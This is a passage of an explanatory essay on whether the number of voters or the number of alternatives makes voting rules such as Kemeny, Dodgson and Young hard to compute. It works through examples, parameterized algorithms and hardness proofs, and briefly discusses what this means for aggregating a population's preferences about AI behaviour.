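# Whether the number of voters or the number of alternatives makes social choice hard to compute

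## Voters, alternatives and what makes a voting rule hard to compute

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine several people's preferences into one collective decision. The standard problem is an election, in which each voter ranks the same set of alternatives and a voting rule turns the rankings into a winner or a collective ranking. The subject goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and its modern form dates from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice* that for decades after Arrow, theorists compared rules by their fairness and neglected the effort of working out the result. Computer scientists took up that question in the late 1980s and found that for several attractive rules, nobody knows a method that reliably finds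 the winner of a large election in reasonable time. But an election can be large because it has many voters or many alternatives, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of growth to increase the computing time equally.

### Three voters and a cycle

Let n be the number of voters and m the number of alternatives. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. A profile with three voters and three alternatives is enough to show where the difficulty begins. The first voter ranks the alternatives ABC (A best, C worst), the second ranks them BCA and the third ranks them CAB.

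Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority margin of one alternative over another is the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other, so each of these three margins is 1. The majority preferences form a cycle even though no single voter's preferences do, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. An alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. There is none here, so a rule designed to follow the majority needs a way to choose which majority to overrule.

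### Five rules

The Borda rule avoids the problem by counting points. An alternative gets one point from a voter for every alternative that the voter ranks below it, so with three alternatives a ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points. In the cycle, each alternative gets 3 points, so all three tie.

The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny defined in 1959, chooses the collective ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters. Each voter adds one disagreement for every pair of alternatives that they order differently from the collective ranking. If the collective ranking is ABC, the first voter (ABC) disagrees about no pairs. The second (BCA) disagrees about two, since this voter puts both B and C above A. The third (CAB) also disagrees about two, since this voter puts C above both A and B. The Kemeny score of ABC is therefore 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. BCA and CAB also score 4, and the other three rankings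 score 5, so the rule leaves a three-way tie.

The Slater rule is similar to the Kemeny rule but ignores the size of each majority. It chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise majorities. ABC contradicts only one, the majority for C over A. The Kemeny rule penalizes a ranking more for overruling a majority of 99 to 1 than for overruling one of 51 to 49, while the Slater rule counts each as one contradiction.

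Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a different solution in 1876. The Dodgson rule chooses the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives in the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. A loses only to C, and swapping the two in the second voter's ballot turns BCA into BAC, after which A beats both rivals by two to one. So A has a Dodgson score of 1, and by symmetry so do B and C. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) presents the same example as a vote by the Queen, the Duchess and Alice on whether to behead the March Hare, the Hatter or the Dormouse.

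Unlike Dodgson's rule, which edits ballots, the Young rule removes voters. It chooses the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to beat every other by majority. Removing the second voter only ties A with C, so A needs two removals. Under H. Peyton Young's 1977 definition, a tie is enough, so A would need only one. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson’s Rule and Young’s Rule*, distinguish the two versions and call the strict one StrongYoung, which is the version that "the Young rule" refers to here.

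All voting rules produce a tie on a perfectly symmetrical cycle, but they can pick different winners in an example that Brandt and colleagues adapt from Condorcet. Of eleven voters, four rank the alternatives Peter > Paul > James, three Paul > James > Peter, two Paul > Peter > James, and two James > Peter > Paul. Paul wins under the Borda rule with 14 points to Peter's 12. However, six voters prefer Peter to Paul and six prefer Peter to James, so Peter is the Condorcet winner, and the Kemeny, Slater, Dodgson and Young rules all elect him.

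The rules also differ in how much of the profile they use. The Slater rule uses only the direction of each pairwise majority, while the Kemeny and Borda rules also use the margin. For all three, a table with one entry for each pair of alternatives is enough, however many voters there are. The Dodgson and Young rules require more than that table because their results also depend on which preferences appear together on the same ballot.

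### Which rules are hard

Computing a Borda winner takes one pass through the ballots and about n times m additions for n voters and m alternatives. With a million voters and ten alternatives, that is about ten million additions, a trivial amount of work for a computer. In *Computational Social Choice 2023*, Endriss (2023) lists the Borda rule as easy, along with plurality, veto and the Copeland rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise majority contests. The Copeland rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so electing Condorcet winners does not by itself make a rule hard to compute.

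The Kemeny rule looks harder to compute. Finding the Kemeny score of one ranking is easy, but m alternatives have m! rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). That is 6 for three alternatives, about 3.6 million for ten, and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. A huge number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard, because a list of twenty numbers has as many possible orders and a computer sorts it instantly.

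Complexity theory provides evidence that a problem is hard to compute. Theorists treat a problem as tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), which almost nobody expects.

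Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) first linked this theory to voting in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. They proved that determining whether a particular alternative has won under the Dodgson rule is NP-hard, and they suggested a class of "impracticality theorems" to the effect that any fair voting scheme must sometimes need excessive computation. On a page of Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi points out that a winner's term of office might run out before anyone could establish who had won. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, credit the same 1989 work with showing the hardness of the Kemeny rule, which Olivier Hudry and others found independently at about the same time.

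The Slater rule took longer to prove hard. Finding a Slater ranking amounts to drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pairwise contest, then reversing as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains. Theorists had long known this problem to be NP-hard for arbitrary diagrams of arrows. The case in which every pair of alternatives has an arrow remained open until Alon, Conitzer, and Charbit and colleagues separately proved that it is NP-hard too, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number* (2017) recounts.

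All four rules are complete for "parallel access to NP", a class a little above NP. A problem belongs to this class if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it after sending one batch of questions to an imaginary solver for NP problems, with no question depending on the answer to another. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

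The Dodgson rule shows why a batch of questions is needed. A list of swaps quickly proves that an alternative's score is at most some number, but a winner's score must also be no higher than any other alternative's, and there is no apparent proof of that which is comparably short. We can instead ask about every alternative and every plausible score at once. With n voters and m alternatives, moving an alternative to the top of every ballot takes at most n(m − 1) swaps, so nm(m − 1) questions are enough. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (1997), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved that the Dodgson winner problem is complete for parallel access to NP. Rothe and colleagues proved the same for the Young rule, and Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved it for the Kemeny rule in 2005. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) added the Slater rule.

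### Why NP-hardness does not settle the blame

An algorithm receives an election with n voters and m alternatives as n ballots with m entries each, so the size of its input is roughly n times m. NP-hardness is defined in terms of this total size. Unless P equals NP, it rules out an algorithm that is fast on every large election, but it does not show whether the hard elections are hard because of the number of voters, the number of alternatives or both.

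The hardness proofs usually let both the number of voters and the number of alternatives grow. Hemaspaandra and colleagues start from a matching problem. Given three sets of q elements each and t triples, each containing one element from each set, the problem is to decide whether some q of the triples cover every element exactly once. Their construction turns each element into an alternative and adds three more, including c, the alternative whose score is in question. It turns each triple into a voter who ranks the triple's three elements immediately above c, with a blocking alternative above those. Another t − 1 voters rank c first. This leaves c exactly one vote short against each of the 3q elements. If a perfect matching exists, c can gain those votes with 3q swaps by moving up three places on the ballots of the q matching triples. If none exists, at least one swap must move c past a blocking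 alternative or an element it has already beaten, and the score is 3q + 1. A fast method for computing Dodgson scores would therefore solve the matching problem quickly too.

The election in this proof has 3q + 3 alternatives and 2t − 1 voters. Both numbers grow as the matching problem gets harder, so the proof does not show what would happen if one of them stayed small.

How hard a winner is to compute also depends on voters' preferences and on the details of the rule. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the alternatives can be placed on a line from left to right so that every voter likes them less the further they lie, in either direction, from a favourite point. Caragiannis and colleagues report that the Dodgson and Young winner problems can then be solved in polynomial time, however many voters and alternatives there are. A small change to the rule can have the same effect. Rothe and colleagues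 showed that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the winners in polynomial time under Peter Fishburn's variant of the Dodgson rule. This variant makes many copies of every ballot and takes the limit of the score per copy as the number of copies grows.

### Measuring voters and alternatives separately

Directly after their completeness theorem, Hemaspaandra and colleagues asked whether the complexity comes from the number of alternatives or is already present when that number is fixed. Drawing on Bartholdi and colleagues, they answered that Dodgson scores can be computed in polynomial time for every fixed number of alternatives. They added that the same holds for every fixed number of voters, so at this level of detail the two numbers seem equally responsible for the complexity.

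A parameter is a part of the input, such as the number of voters n or the number of alternatives m, whose effect on running time is measured separately. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) recommends both as parameters because in many applications one is small compared with the other. For example, a national election has millions of voters and a handful of parties, while a program that merges the results of four search engines treats the engines as voters and thousands of web pages as alternatives.

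Hemaspaandra and colleagues reported that the problem is *polynomial for each fixed value* of the parameter. That is a weak guarantee, because the exponent may grow with the parameter. Under the Dodgson rule with n voters and m alternatives, only swaps that move an alternative up can help it, so one can try every position for it in every ballot, which gives at most m^n combinations. With 1,000 alternatives, that is a manageable billion for three voters but an unmanageable 10^30 for ten. The algorithms that Hemaspaandra and colleagues had in mind for a fixed number of alternatives are no better, because their exponent grows exponentially with m.

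A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it can be solvable in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is the parameter and f may be any function, however fast it grows. The exponent of the polynomial then does not depend on k. Caragiannis and colleagues give a simple example, the Young rule with n as the parameter. An algorithm can try all 2^n subsets of the voters and check in each whether the alternative beats all others, which takes about 2^n × nm steps. With ten voters and 1,000 alternatives, that is about ten million steps instead of 10^30. For the Kemeny rule with m as the parameter, going through every ranking takes about m! × nm² steps, and this is one of several methods that work when there are few alternatives.

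Some problems probably have no such algorithm. A problem is *W[1]-hard* for a parameter if it is at least as hard as every problem in a class called W[1]. Theorists believe that such problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, much as they believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Computing Dodgson scores is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of voters. A running time like m^n may be reduced somewhat, but theorists don't expect to reduce it to one like 2^n × m², where the exponent of m doesn't depend on n.

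In the worst case, a problem is *NP-hard at a constant value* of the parameter, and even the weak guarantee fails. With the parameter fixed at 4, for example, the known exact algorithms still need roughly 2^m steps. The Kemeny rule is NP-hard for a constant number of voters. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number* proves this for four voters, and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) proves it for three.

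If a voting rule is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of alternatives, m, then keeping m small removes the difficulty, which can fairly be attributed to the number of alternatives. Keeping the number of voters, n, small does not remove the difficulty if a rule is W[1]-hard in n or NP-hard at a constant n, so the number of voters is at most a contributing cause. *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (2018) notes that finding the winner is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of alternatives for the Dodgson, Young and Kemeny rules. The 1997 results were too coarse to show this asymmetry between voters and alternatives.

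### An argument about populations and AI behaviour

The asymmetry has acquired a new use because of AI systems that serve very many people at once. If such a system is to behave as its users, or the public, would collectively prefer, then those people are the voters and the system's possible behaviours are the alternatives. The number of voters has a ceiling of about eight billion. The number of alternatives has no ceiling worth the name: a language model that builds its replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10^470 different replies of 100 fragments, and a behaviour in the full sense would specify a reply to every possible request. Developers do not try to list these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, they fit a scoring function to people's comparisons of a small sample of responses. It is natural to suspect that the size of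 the population was never the hard part. Spelled out, the suspicion is an argument with four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others:

1. Extra voters cost little when the alternatives are few.
2. Hard voting rules stay hard with very few voters.
3. The possible behaviours of an AI system are far too many to list.
4. So combining the preferences of a whole population is easy, and the space of behaviours is the real bottleneck.

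The claim that hard rules stay hard with few voters is too strong. It holds for the Kemeny rule but not for the Young rule, where searching all 2^n subsets of a few voters is quick. For the Dodgson rule, it depends on whether m^n counts as hard. As Endriss stresses, all NP-hardness results also concern the worst case, and the elections people actually hold may be much easier.

The step to the conclusion also has a gap, because every running time above assumes that the ballots are already in the computer, with every alternative ranked. This leaves out the work of asking people for their rankings, which grows with the population even when the arithmetic does not. The assumption also fails when there are too many alternatives to list. With 10^470 alternatives, the Borda rule, which is easy by every definition given here, is as infeasible as the Kemeny rule, because no voter or computer could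 get through a whole ballot.

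## What extra voters cost when the alternatives are few

Premise 1 is plainly true of the Borda rule, under which another voter adds only about m additions. For the hard rules, its truth depends on whether the slow part of the computation has to use the ballots again. Under the Kemeny rule it never does. Under the Dodgson and Young rules it does, but with few alternatives a large electorate casts many identical ballots, which an algorithm can handle as a group.

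### The margin table

The Kemeny rule counts disagreements pair by pair, so a program can read each ballot once, adjust one running total for each pair, and then discard the ballot. At the end it has m(m − 1)/2 majority margins, which is 190 numbers for 20 alternatives, however many people vote. If a has a margin of w over b among n voters, then (n − w)/2 of them prefer b to a, so every count of disagreements can be computed from the margins and n.

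Among the eleven voters who chose between Peter, Paul and James, Peter has a margin of 1 over Paul (six votes to five) and of 1 over James, and Paul has a margin of 7 over James (nine to two). Eleven million voters in the same proportions would also give three margins, each a million times larger. A thousand polling stations can each build their own table of margins, and the national table is the sum of these.

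### Building a ranking from subsets

There are still m! possible rankings to search. Betzler, Fellows and colleagues (2009), in *Fixed-parameter algorithms for Kemeny rankings*, avoid checking every one by using a dynamic program, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and uses them to solve larger versions. Here the small versions are elections restricted to a subset of the alternatives.

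1. For each single alternative, store a score of 0, since there is nothing to disagree about.
2. Go through the larger subsets in order of size. For a subset S, try each member c at the top. Count the voters who prefer b to c, for every other member b, and add up these counts. Then add the stored score of S without c.
3. Store the smallest total for S, along with the c that produced it.
4. The total for the full set is the Kemeny score. To recover the ranking, read off the stored top alternative, remove it, look up the top of what is left, and so on down.

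Written as a formula, with T(S) for the stored score, the update is

T(S) = the minimum over c in S of [ T(S without c) + Σ (number of voters who prefer b to c) ],

where the sum runs over the other members b of S. It works because, once c is on top, the disagreements that involve c depend on which alternatives are below it and not on their order. The best way to arrange the others is therefore the same as if c did not exist, and the program can forget every other arrangement of them.

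In the eleven-voter example, the lowest score is 5 for Peter and Paul and 5 for Peter and James, both with Peter on top, and 2 for Paul and James, with Paul on top. For all three, putting Peter on top gives 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, putting Paul on top gives 6 + 2 + 5 = 13, and putting James on top gives 6 + 9 + 5 = 20. The last number in each sum is the lowest score for the remaining two. The lowest total is 12, so the Kemeny ranking is Peter, Paul, James.

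Storing one ranking per subset is enough to find a winner but doesn't reveal ties or near-ties. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) extends the method by storing up to r of the best rankings for each subset. The update step is otherwise the same.

### Many voters against many alternatives

The program visits about 2^m subsets and makes m(m − 1) × 2^(m−2) additions. The number of voters affects only the work of building the table, which adds n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons to the total.

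| Voters | Alternatives | Ballot comparisons | Subsets | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 1.9 billion | about 1 million | about 100 million |
| 8 billion | 20 | 1.5 trillion | about 1 million | about 100 million |
| 3 | 60 | 5,310 | about 10^18 | about 10^21 |

In the election with ten million voters, finding the best of 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, supposedly the hard part, takes about a twentieth as much work as reading the ballots. Even if everyone on Earth voted, a computer making a billion comparisons a second would finish the table in about 25 minutes. With three voters and 60 alternatives, the table is ready at once, but the search would take some 32,000 years at a billion additions a second. Storing a single byte for each subset would require a billion gigabytes.

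One more voter in the first election adds 190 comparisons, while a twenty-first alternative adds 200 million, 20 for each ballot, and doubles the number of subsets.

*Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2009) reports running times for an implementation of the dynamic program. It was practical for up to about 30 alternatives, and the number of votes hardly affected the running time. One set of tests used Formula One seasons, with each race as a voter and each driver as an alternative, and the program found the Kemeny ranking for almost every season from 1961 to 2008 within a few hours. In another set, which merged web search results, the running time rose more than 700-fold, from 0.281 seconds for an election with 11 alternatives to more than 200 seconds for one with 18.

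The 18-alternative election also shows that the difficulty does not depend on m alone. A different algorithm, which branches only over groups of alternatives on which the voters disagree, solved it in 0.291 seconds. The same algorithm did badly on the Formula One seasons, where at least 90 per cent of the pairs of drivers finished in different orders in different races. The dynamic program's running-time guarantee holds however much the voters disagree, but elections with more agreement may be solvable in far less time.

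### Grouping identical ballots

The Dodgson and Young rules can't be computed from the margin table alone, because they depend on which preferences appear together on a ballot. Under Dodgson's rule, an alternative that needs one more vote against each of two rivals can gain both votes with two swaps if the rivals are ranked immediately above it on the same ballot, but it needs more swaps if other alternatives always separate it from them.

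With m alternatives, there are only m! possible ballots. An election with four alternatives can therefore be recorded as at most 24 counts, one for each possible ballot, even if ten million people vote. The Dodgson and Young rules treat voters alike, so these counts are enough to determine the result.

Some of the m! types can also be merged. In a Dodgson election, only upward moves help an alternative a, so the order of the alternatives below a does not matter. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (McCabe-Dansted, 2010) uses this to reduce the number of types to less than (m − 1)! × e, where e is about 2.718. For five alternatives, that is 65 types instead of 120.

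Bartholdi and colleagues turned the Dodgson score into an integer linear program. A linear program asks for the values of some variables that make a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. In an integer linear program, the values must also be whole numbers. To find the Dodgson score of an alternative a, let Nᵢ be the number of ballots of type i, and let xᵢⱼ be the number of those ballots on which a moves up j places. The program is then:

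- minimise Σ j × xᵢⱼ, the total number of swaps;
- for each type i, require Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = Nᵢ, so that every ballot is accounted for (with j = 0 if it stays as it is);
- for each rival b, require Σ eᵢⱼᵦ × xᵢⱼ ≥ gᵦ, where eᵢⱼᵦ is 1 if moving up j places on a ballot of type i takes a past b, and 0 if not, and gᵦ is the number of votes that a must gain to beat b;
- require every xᵢⱼ to be a whole number and at least 0.

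James, for example, loses to Peter by five votes to six and to Paul by two to nine, so to beat both he must gain one vote against Peter and four against Paul. On four ballots, the order is Peter, Paul, James. Moving James up one place on three of them and two places on the fourth gains exactly those votes and takes 3 + 2 = 5 swaps. Fewer swaps would not be enough, because each one gains him only one vote against one rival.

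For the Young score, the variables are the numbers of ballots to keep. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, write the program for Young's original definition, in which ties are enough. With strict majorities, and with yᵢ for the number of ballots of type i that stay, it becomes:

- maximise Σ yᵢ;
- for each type i, require yᵢ to be a whole number from 0 to Nᵢ;
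- for each rival b, require the kept ballots that rank a above b to outnumber those that rank b above a by at least 1.

James can keep only three of the eleven ballots, the two that rank him first and one of the three that rank him between Paul and Peter, so his Young score is 8. This program can merge more ballots than the Dodgson one because it uses only the set of rivals ranked above a, not their order. With m alternatives there are 2^(m−1) types of ballot, or 512 for ten alternatives.

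### Why the time grows with the logarithm of n

Solving integer linear programs is NP-hard in general. But in 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that, for any fixed number of variables, an algorithm can solve them in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write down all the coefficients and limits.

Lenstra's proof is geometric. If fractions are allowed, the solutions that satisfy all the inequalities form a solid body with one dimension for each variable. If the body is wide enough in every direction, it must contain a whole-number point. If it is thin in some direction, any whole-number points lie on a few parallel slices, and the same reasoning applies to each slice, which has one dimension fewer. The number of slices to check depends on the number of dimensions and not on the size of the body, so a larger electorate can make the body larger without adding slices to check.

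In both voting programs, the number of variables depends only on m. Extra voters change only the counts Nᵢ and the required gains, and a number up to n has about log₂ n binary digits. Once the ballots are counted, going from ten million voters to eight billion lengthens these numbers from at most 24 binary digits to at most 33 and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

McCabe-Dansted first showed in 2006 that computing the Dodgson score is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of alternatives, m, as Fellows, Jansen and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Determining the Winner of a Dodgson Election is Hard*. This was a considerable improvement on the algorithms of the 1990s, whose running times had an exponent that depended on m.

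### What the guarantee is worth

The running-time guarantee includes a very large function of m, the number of alternatives. There are 24 possible ballots for four alternatives, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten, and a Dodgson program can have up to e times that many variables. The guaranteed running time of Lenstra's method grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Two to the power of 3,628,800 has more than a million digits, so the theorem's guarantee has no practical use for ten alternatives.

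Grouping also saves less as m grows. With ten million voters and ten alternatives, there are fewer than three voters per possible ballot. With 20 alternatives, there are about 300 million possible ballots for every person alive, and possibly no two voters would submit the same ranking. The Kemeny margin table for 20 alternatives still has only 190 entries. "Few alternatives" therefore means roughly 20 or 30 for the Kemeny rule and perhaps four or five for the Dodgson rule, if one wants a worst-case guarantee.

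In a list of open challenges, Bredereck and co-authors called Lenstra's result "mainly of theoretical interest" and asked for direct algorithms to replace it. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich answered part of this challenge in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (2018). The earlier bounds for the Dodgson and Young scores were double-exponential, 2^(2^O(m)) times a polynomial in n, where O(m) means at most some constant times m. Their bound is 2^O(m⁶ log m) × n³, which they describe as the first improvement for the Young score since 1977.

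Their method assigns each voter a separate block of variables instead of grouping voters, and only a few constraints link the blocks. It uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of a block, which is polynomial in m, but not with the number of blocks.

This is a clear advance as a theorem about growth, but it does not make elections with ten alternatives easy. If all the hidden constants were 1, an assumption made only to get a feel for the formulas, the new bound would be smaller than the old one only with 33 or more alternatives. With five alternatives, the new bound would already be 2 to the power of about 36,000. It also grows faster than logarithmically in the number of voters, n, and n³ is 10^21 for ten million voters. Polynomial growth in n can therefore still mean a lot of computation. For premise 1, the older method gives the stronger result.

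### Large electorates can make the Dodgson rule easier

These bounds describe the worst case, and most Dodgson winners can be found with much less computation. Dropping the requirement that the xᵢⱼ be whole numbers leaves an ordinary linear program, which gives the score under Fishburn's variant of the rule.

To draw level, James needs to gain half a vote against Peter and three and a half against Paul, so his relaxed score is 4, compared with a Dodgson score of 5. In an election with a million copies of every ballot, he would need 500,001 votes against Peter and 3,500,001 against Paul. His Dodgson score would be 4,000,002, barely more than 4 per copy. The extra swap in the small election came from rounding, which matters relatively little when the electorate is large.

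McCabe-Dansted proves that the relaxed score never exceeds the Dodgson score and falls short of it by less than (m − 1)! × (m − 1) × e, if a tie counts as a win. For five alternatives that is less than 261 swaps, no matter how many people vote, and requiring strict majorities adds at most 16. So if the leader's relaxed score is a few hundred swaps better than anyone else's, the leader must also be the Dodgson winner. Even a narrow margin in a national election is usually thousands of votes. McCabe-Dansted judges that computing the relaxed scores for 100 million voters and five alternatives would be trivial for a modern computer.

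A tighter version requires whole-number gains against each rival and rounds the final score up. It failed to pick the Dodgson winner in only one of 43 million simulated elections, one with 25 alternatives and five voters. This would be expected if failures come from having many alternatives and too few ballots to make the effect of rounding negligible.

In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) replace individual voters with a continuum, so that any fraction of the population can change its ballot. They note that the Dodgson and Young winner problems can then be solved in polynomial time even as the number of alternatives grows, while the Kemeny and Slater problems stay as hard as before. These two stay hard because copying every ballot never changes a Kemeny or Slater winner, so replacing a small electorate with a continuum makes no difference.

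All four rules are hard to compute only when there are many alternatives, but for the Dodgson and Young rules to be hard, the ballots must also be indivisible. The matching proof for the Dodgson rule relied on indivisibility, since each missing vote had to come from a whole ballot. The continuum results concern variants of these two rules, and the original rules remain NP-hard for finite electorates, however large.

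### Ballots as counts

Most complexity results, including those of Hemaspaandra and colleagues, assume that the input lists each voter's ballot separately. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra study what they call high-multiplicity representation, which lists each distinct ranking once, with the number of voters who cast it. Three voters with the ranking ABC and one with BCA become "3 × ABC, 1 × BCA". PrefLib, an online library of election data, stores its elections this way.

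Replacing the list of ballots with a count for each ranking makes "polynomial time" a stricter standard, because the input can be far shorter. Ten million ballots over four alternatives make a list of ten million entries, but the same election takes only 24 counts of at most 24 binary digits each, or at most 576 digits in all. An algorithm that takes one step per voter runs in time proportional to the length of the list but exponential in the length of the counts. If extra voters did make the computation hard, the difficulty should appear when the input is given as counts.

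When there are few alternatives, extra voters usually don't make a problem intractable. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found no natural problem that can be solved in polynomial time when the votes are listed one by one but not when the input gives only the number of voters casting each distinct vote. A small change to the algorithm is usually enough. An algorithm that adds voters one at a time can instead calculate how many it can add and add them all at once, and one that tries every possible number of voters can use an integer program with a few variables. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* uses such programs to find the winners under a variant of the Dodgson rule from these counts, in polynomial time for any fixed number of alternatives.

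Dynamic programming over vote totals is one technique that stops being efficient when the input gives counts instead of a list of ballots, because the totals can then be exponentially large compared with the input. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra built an artificial rule to demonstrate this. Voters approve or disapprove of each alternative, and an alternative wins if it has exactly half of all the approvals. An organiser who wants to make a particular alternative win by adding others must choose ones whose approval totals add up to a particular number. When the input lists every ballot, the totals are small enough for a program to tabulate every reachable sum, but when it gives counts, the problem is NP-complete.

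The one natural exception they found is the Kemeny rule. When votes are given as counts, its winner problem moves up from parallel access to NP to a class that is at least as large and probably larger. In that class, the algorithm can question the imaginary NP solver one query at a time, basing each on the previous answers.

A single batch of questions no longer seems to be enough because of the range of possible scores. A Kemeny score is at most n × m(m − 1)/2. If the input lists n ballots, an algorithm can include a question about every possible score in one batch. If the input contains only counts, there may be exponentially many possible scores, and the algorithm has to find the right one by repeatedly halving the range. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that nothing easier works in general by encoding a problem about the smallest solutions of logical formulas in the sizes of the majority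 margins, which can be enormous when the input uses counts.

This effect requires many different ballots. If there are only four, with counts k₁ to k₄, every possible score is a sum ℓ₁k₁ + ℓ₂k₂ + ℓ₃k₃ + ℓ₄k₄, where each ℓ is an integer from 0 to m(m − 1)/2. With ten alternatives, there are at most 46⁴ possible scores, about 4.5 million, however large the counts are. The number of possible scores grows only polynomially with m, so one batch of questions is again enough. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra leave open the exact effect of counts for the Dodgson and Young rules.

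The exception does not count against premise 1, because it also depends on the number of alternatives growing. With 20 alternatives, a program can build the margin table by adding counts of votes instead of single votes. The dynamic program then makes the same 100 million additions, on slightly longer numbers.

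## Three voters are enough to make the Kemeny rule hard

Premise 2 is that hard voting rules stay hard with very few voters, and the Kemeny rule is its strongest example. With one voter, the Kemeny ranking is that voter's ballot. With two, either ballot is a Kemeny ranking, because any ranking has one disagreement on each pair the voters order differently, and both ballots have none on the pairs they order the same way. With three voters, the majorities can form a cycle. In July 2026, two researchers independently proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with three voters.

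### Reversing the fewest arcs

The proofs use the same diagram as the Slater rule, with arrows, or arcs, from winners to losers, but they label each arc with the majority margin. Tied pairs have no arc. A collective ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst, and each arc from a lower-ranked alternative to a higher-ranked one represents a majority that the ranking overrules.

If a pair splits six to five, following the majority produces five disagreements and overruling it produces six, which is five plus the margin of 1. Adding this up over all pairs gives

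Kemeny score = Σ (size of the minority on each pair) + Σ (margins of the backward arcs).

The first sum is the same for every ranking, so only the second can be reduced. In the election with Peter, Paul and James, the minorities are 5, 5 and 2, so the first sum is 12. The ranking Peter, Paul, James has no backward arcs and scores 12. The ranking James, Peter, Paul reverses majorities with margins of 1 and 7, so it scores 12 + 1 + 7 = 20.

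A diagram without cycles always has a layout with no backward arcs. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means finding a set of arcs with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycles. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem. If all the margins are equal, the Kemeny and Slater rules choose the same rankings.

### Why the first proofs needed many voters

Carrying the NP-hardness of the feedback arc set problem over to voting requires voters whose majorities produce a given diagram. In 1953, David McGarvey proved that such voters always exist if no pair of alternatives has arcs in both directions. For each arc from a to b, his method adds two voters. One ranks a first and b second, then the other alternatives in some order. The other ranks those other alternatives in the opposite order, then a, then b. Both voters prefer a to b, and they cancel out on every other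 pair, so their only effect is to add 2 to a's margin over b. Repeating this for every arc produces the whole diagram.

With m alternatives, this can take m(m − 1) voters. As *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) recounts, later constructions reduced the number to the order of m/log m, and no construction can improve on that order for all diagrams, because fewer voters have too few possible profiles to produce every diagram. With 100 alternatives, for example, there are 4,950 pairs, and so 2^4950 diagrams with an arc for every pair. Each ballot is one of 100! rankings, or about 2^525, so nine voters have at most 2^4725 possible profiles, which is too few. With 1,000 alternatives, the same calculation requires at least 59 voters.

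A hardness proof based on McGarvey's theorem therefore uses more and more voters as the number of alternatives grows. It leaves open whether a small electorate can produce only diagrams on which the Kemeny rule is easy to compute. Three voters can produce every tie-free diagram on up to seven alternatives, and all but 96 of the 6,880 on eight, not counting relabelled copies. A counting argument proves that there is a tie-free diagram with at most 41 alternatives that five voters cannot produce, but the smallest specific example that Bachmeier and colleagues could name has more than 600 million alternatives.

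However, a hardness proof needs only one family of diagrams that is hard to untangle and that a few voters can produce.

### Four voters and seven voters

Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors found such a family in 2001, while studying how to merge results from several search engines. Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version of the argument, which starts with any diagram and puts a new alternative in the middle of each arc, so that a → b becomes a → e → b. Reversing either half breaks the same cycles as reversing the original arc did. The smallest number of reversals needed to remove all cycles therefore stays the same, and finding it is as hard for the new diagram as for the old one.

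Four voters can produce it:

- Voter 1 ranks each original alternative directly above the midpoints of its outgoing arcs, one such group after another.
- Voter 2 uses the same groups in the opposite order, and also reverses the midpoints within each group. Voters 1 and 2 then agree only that each original alternative is better than its own midpoints.
- Voter 3 ranks each original alternative directly below the midpoints of its incoming arcs, again group by group.
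- Voter 4 reverses the order of voter 3's groups and the midpoints within them. Voters 3 and 4 then agree only that each midpoint is better than the alternative it leads to.

Together, the four ballots give every arc in the new diagram a margin of 2 and leave every other pair tied. Adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots changes no margins, so the Kemeny rule is also NP-hard for every even number of voters above four.

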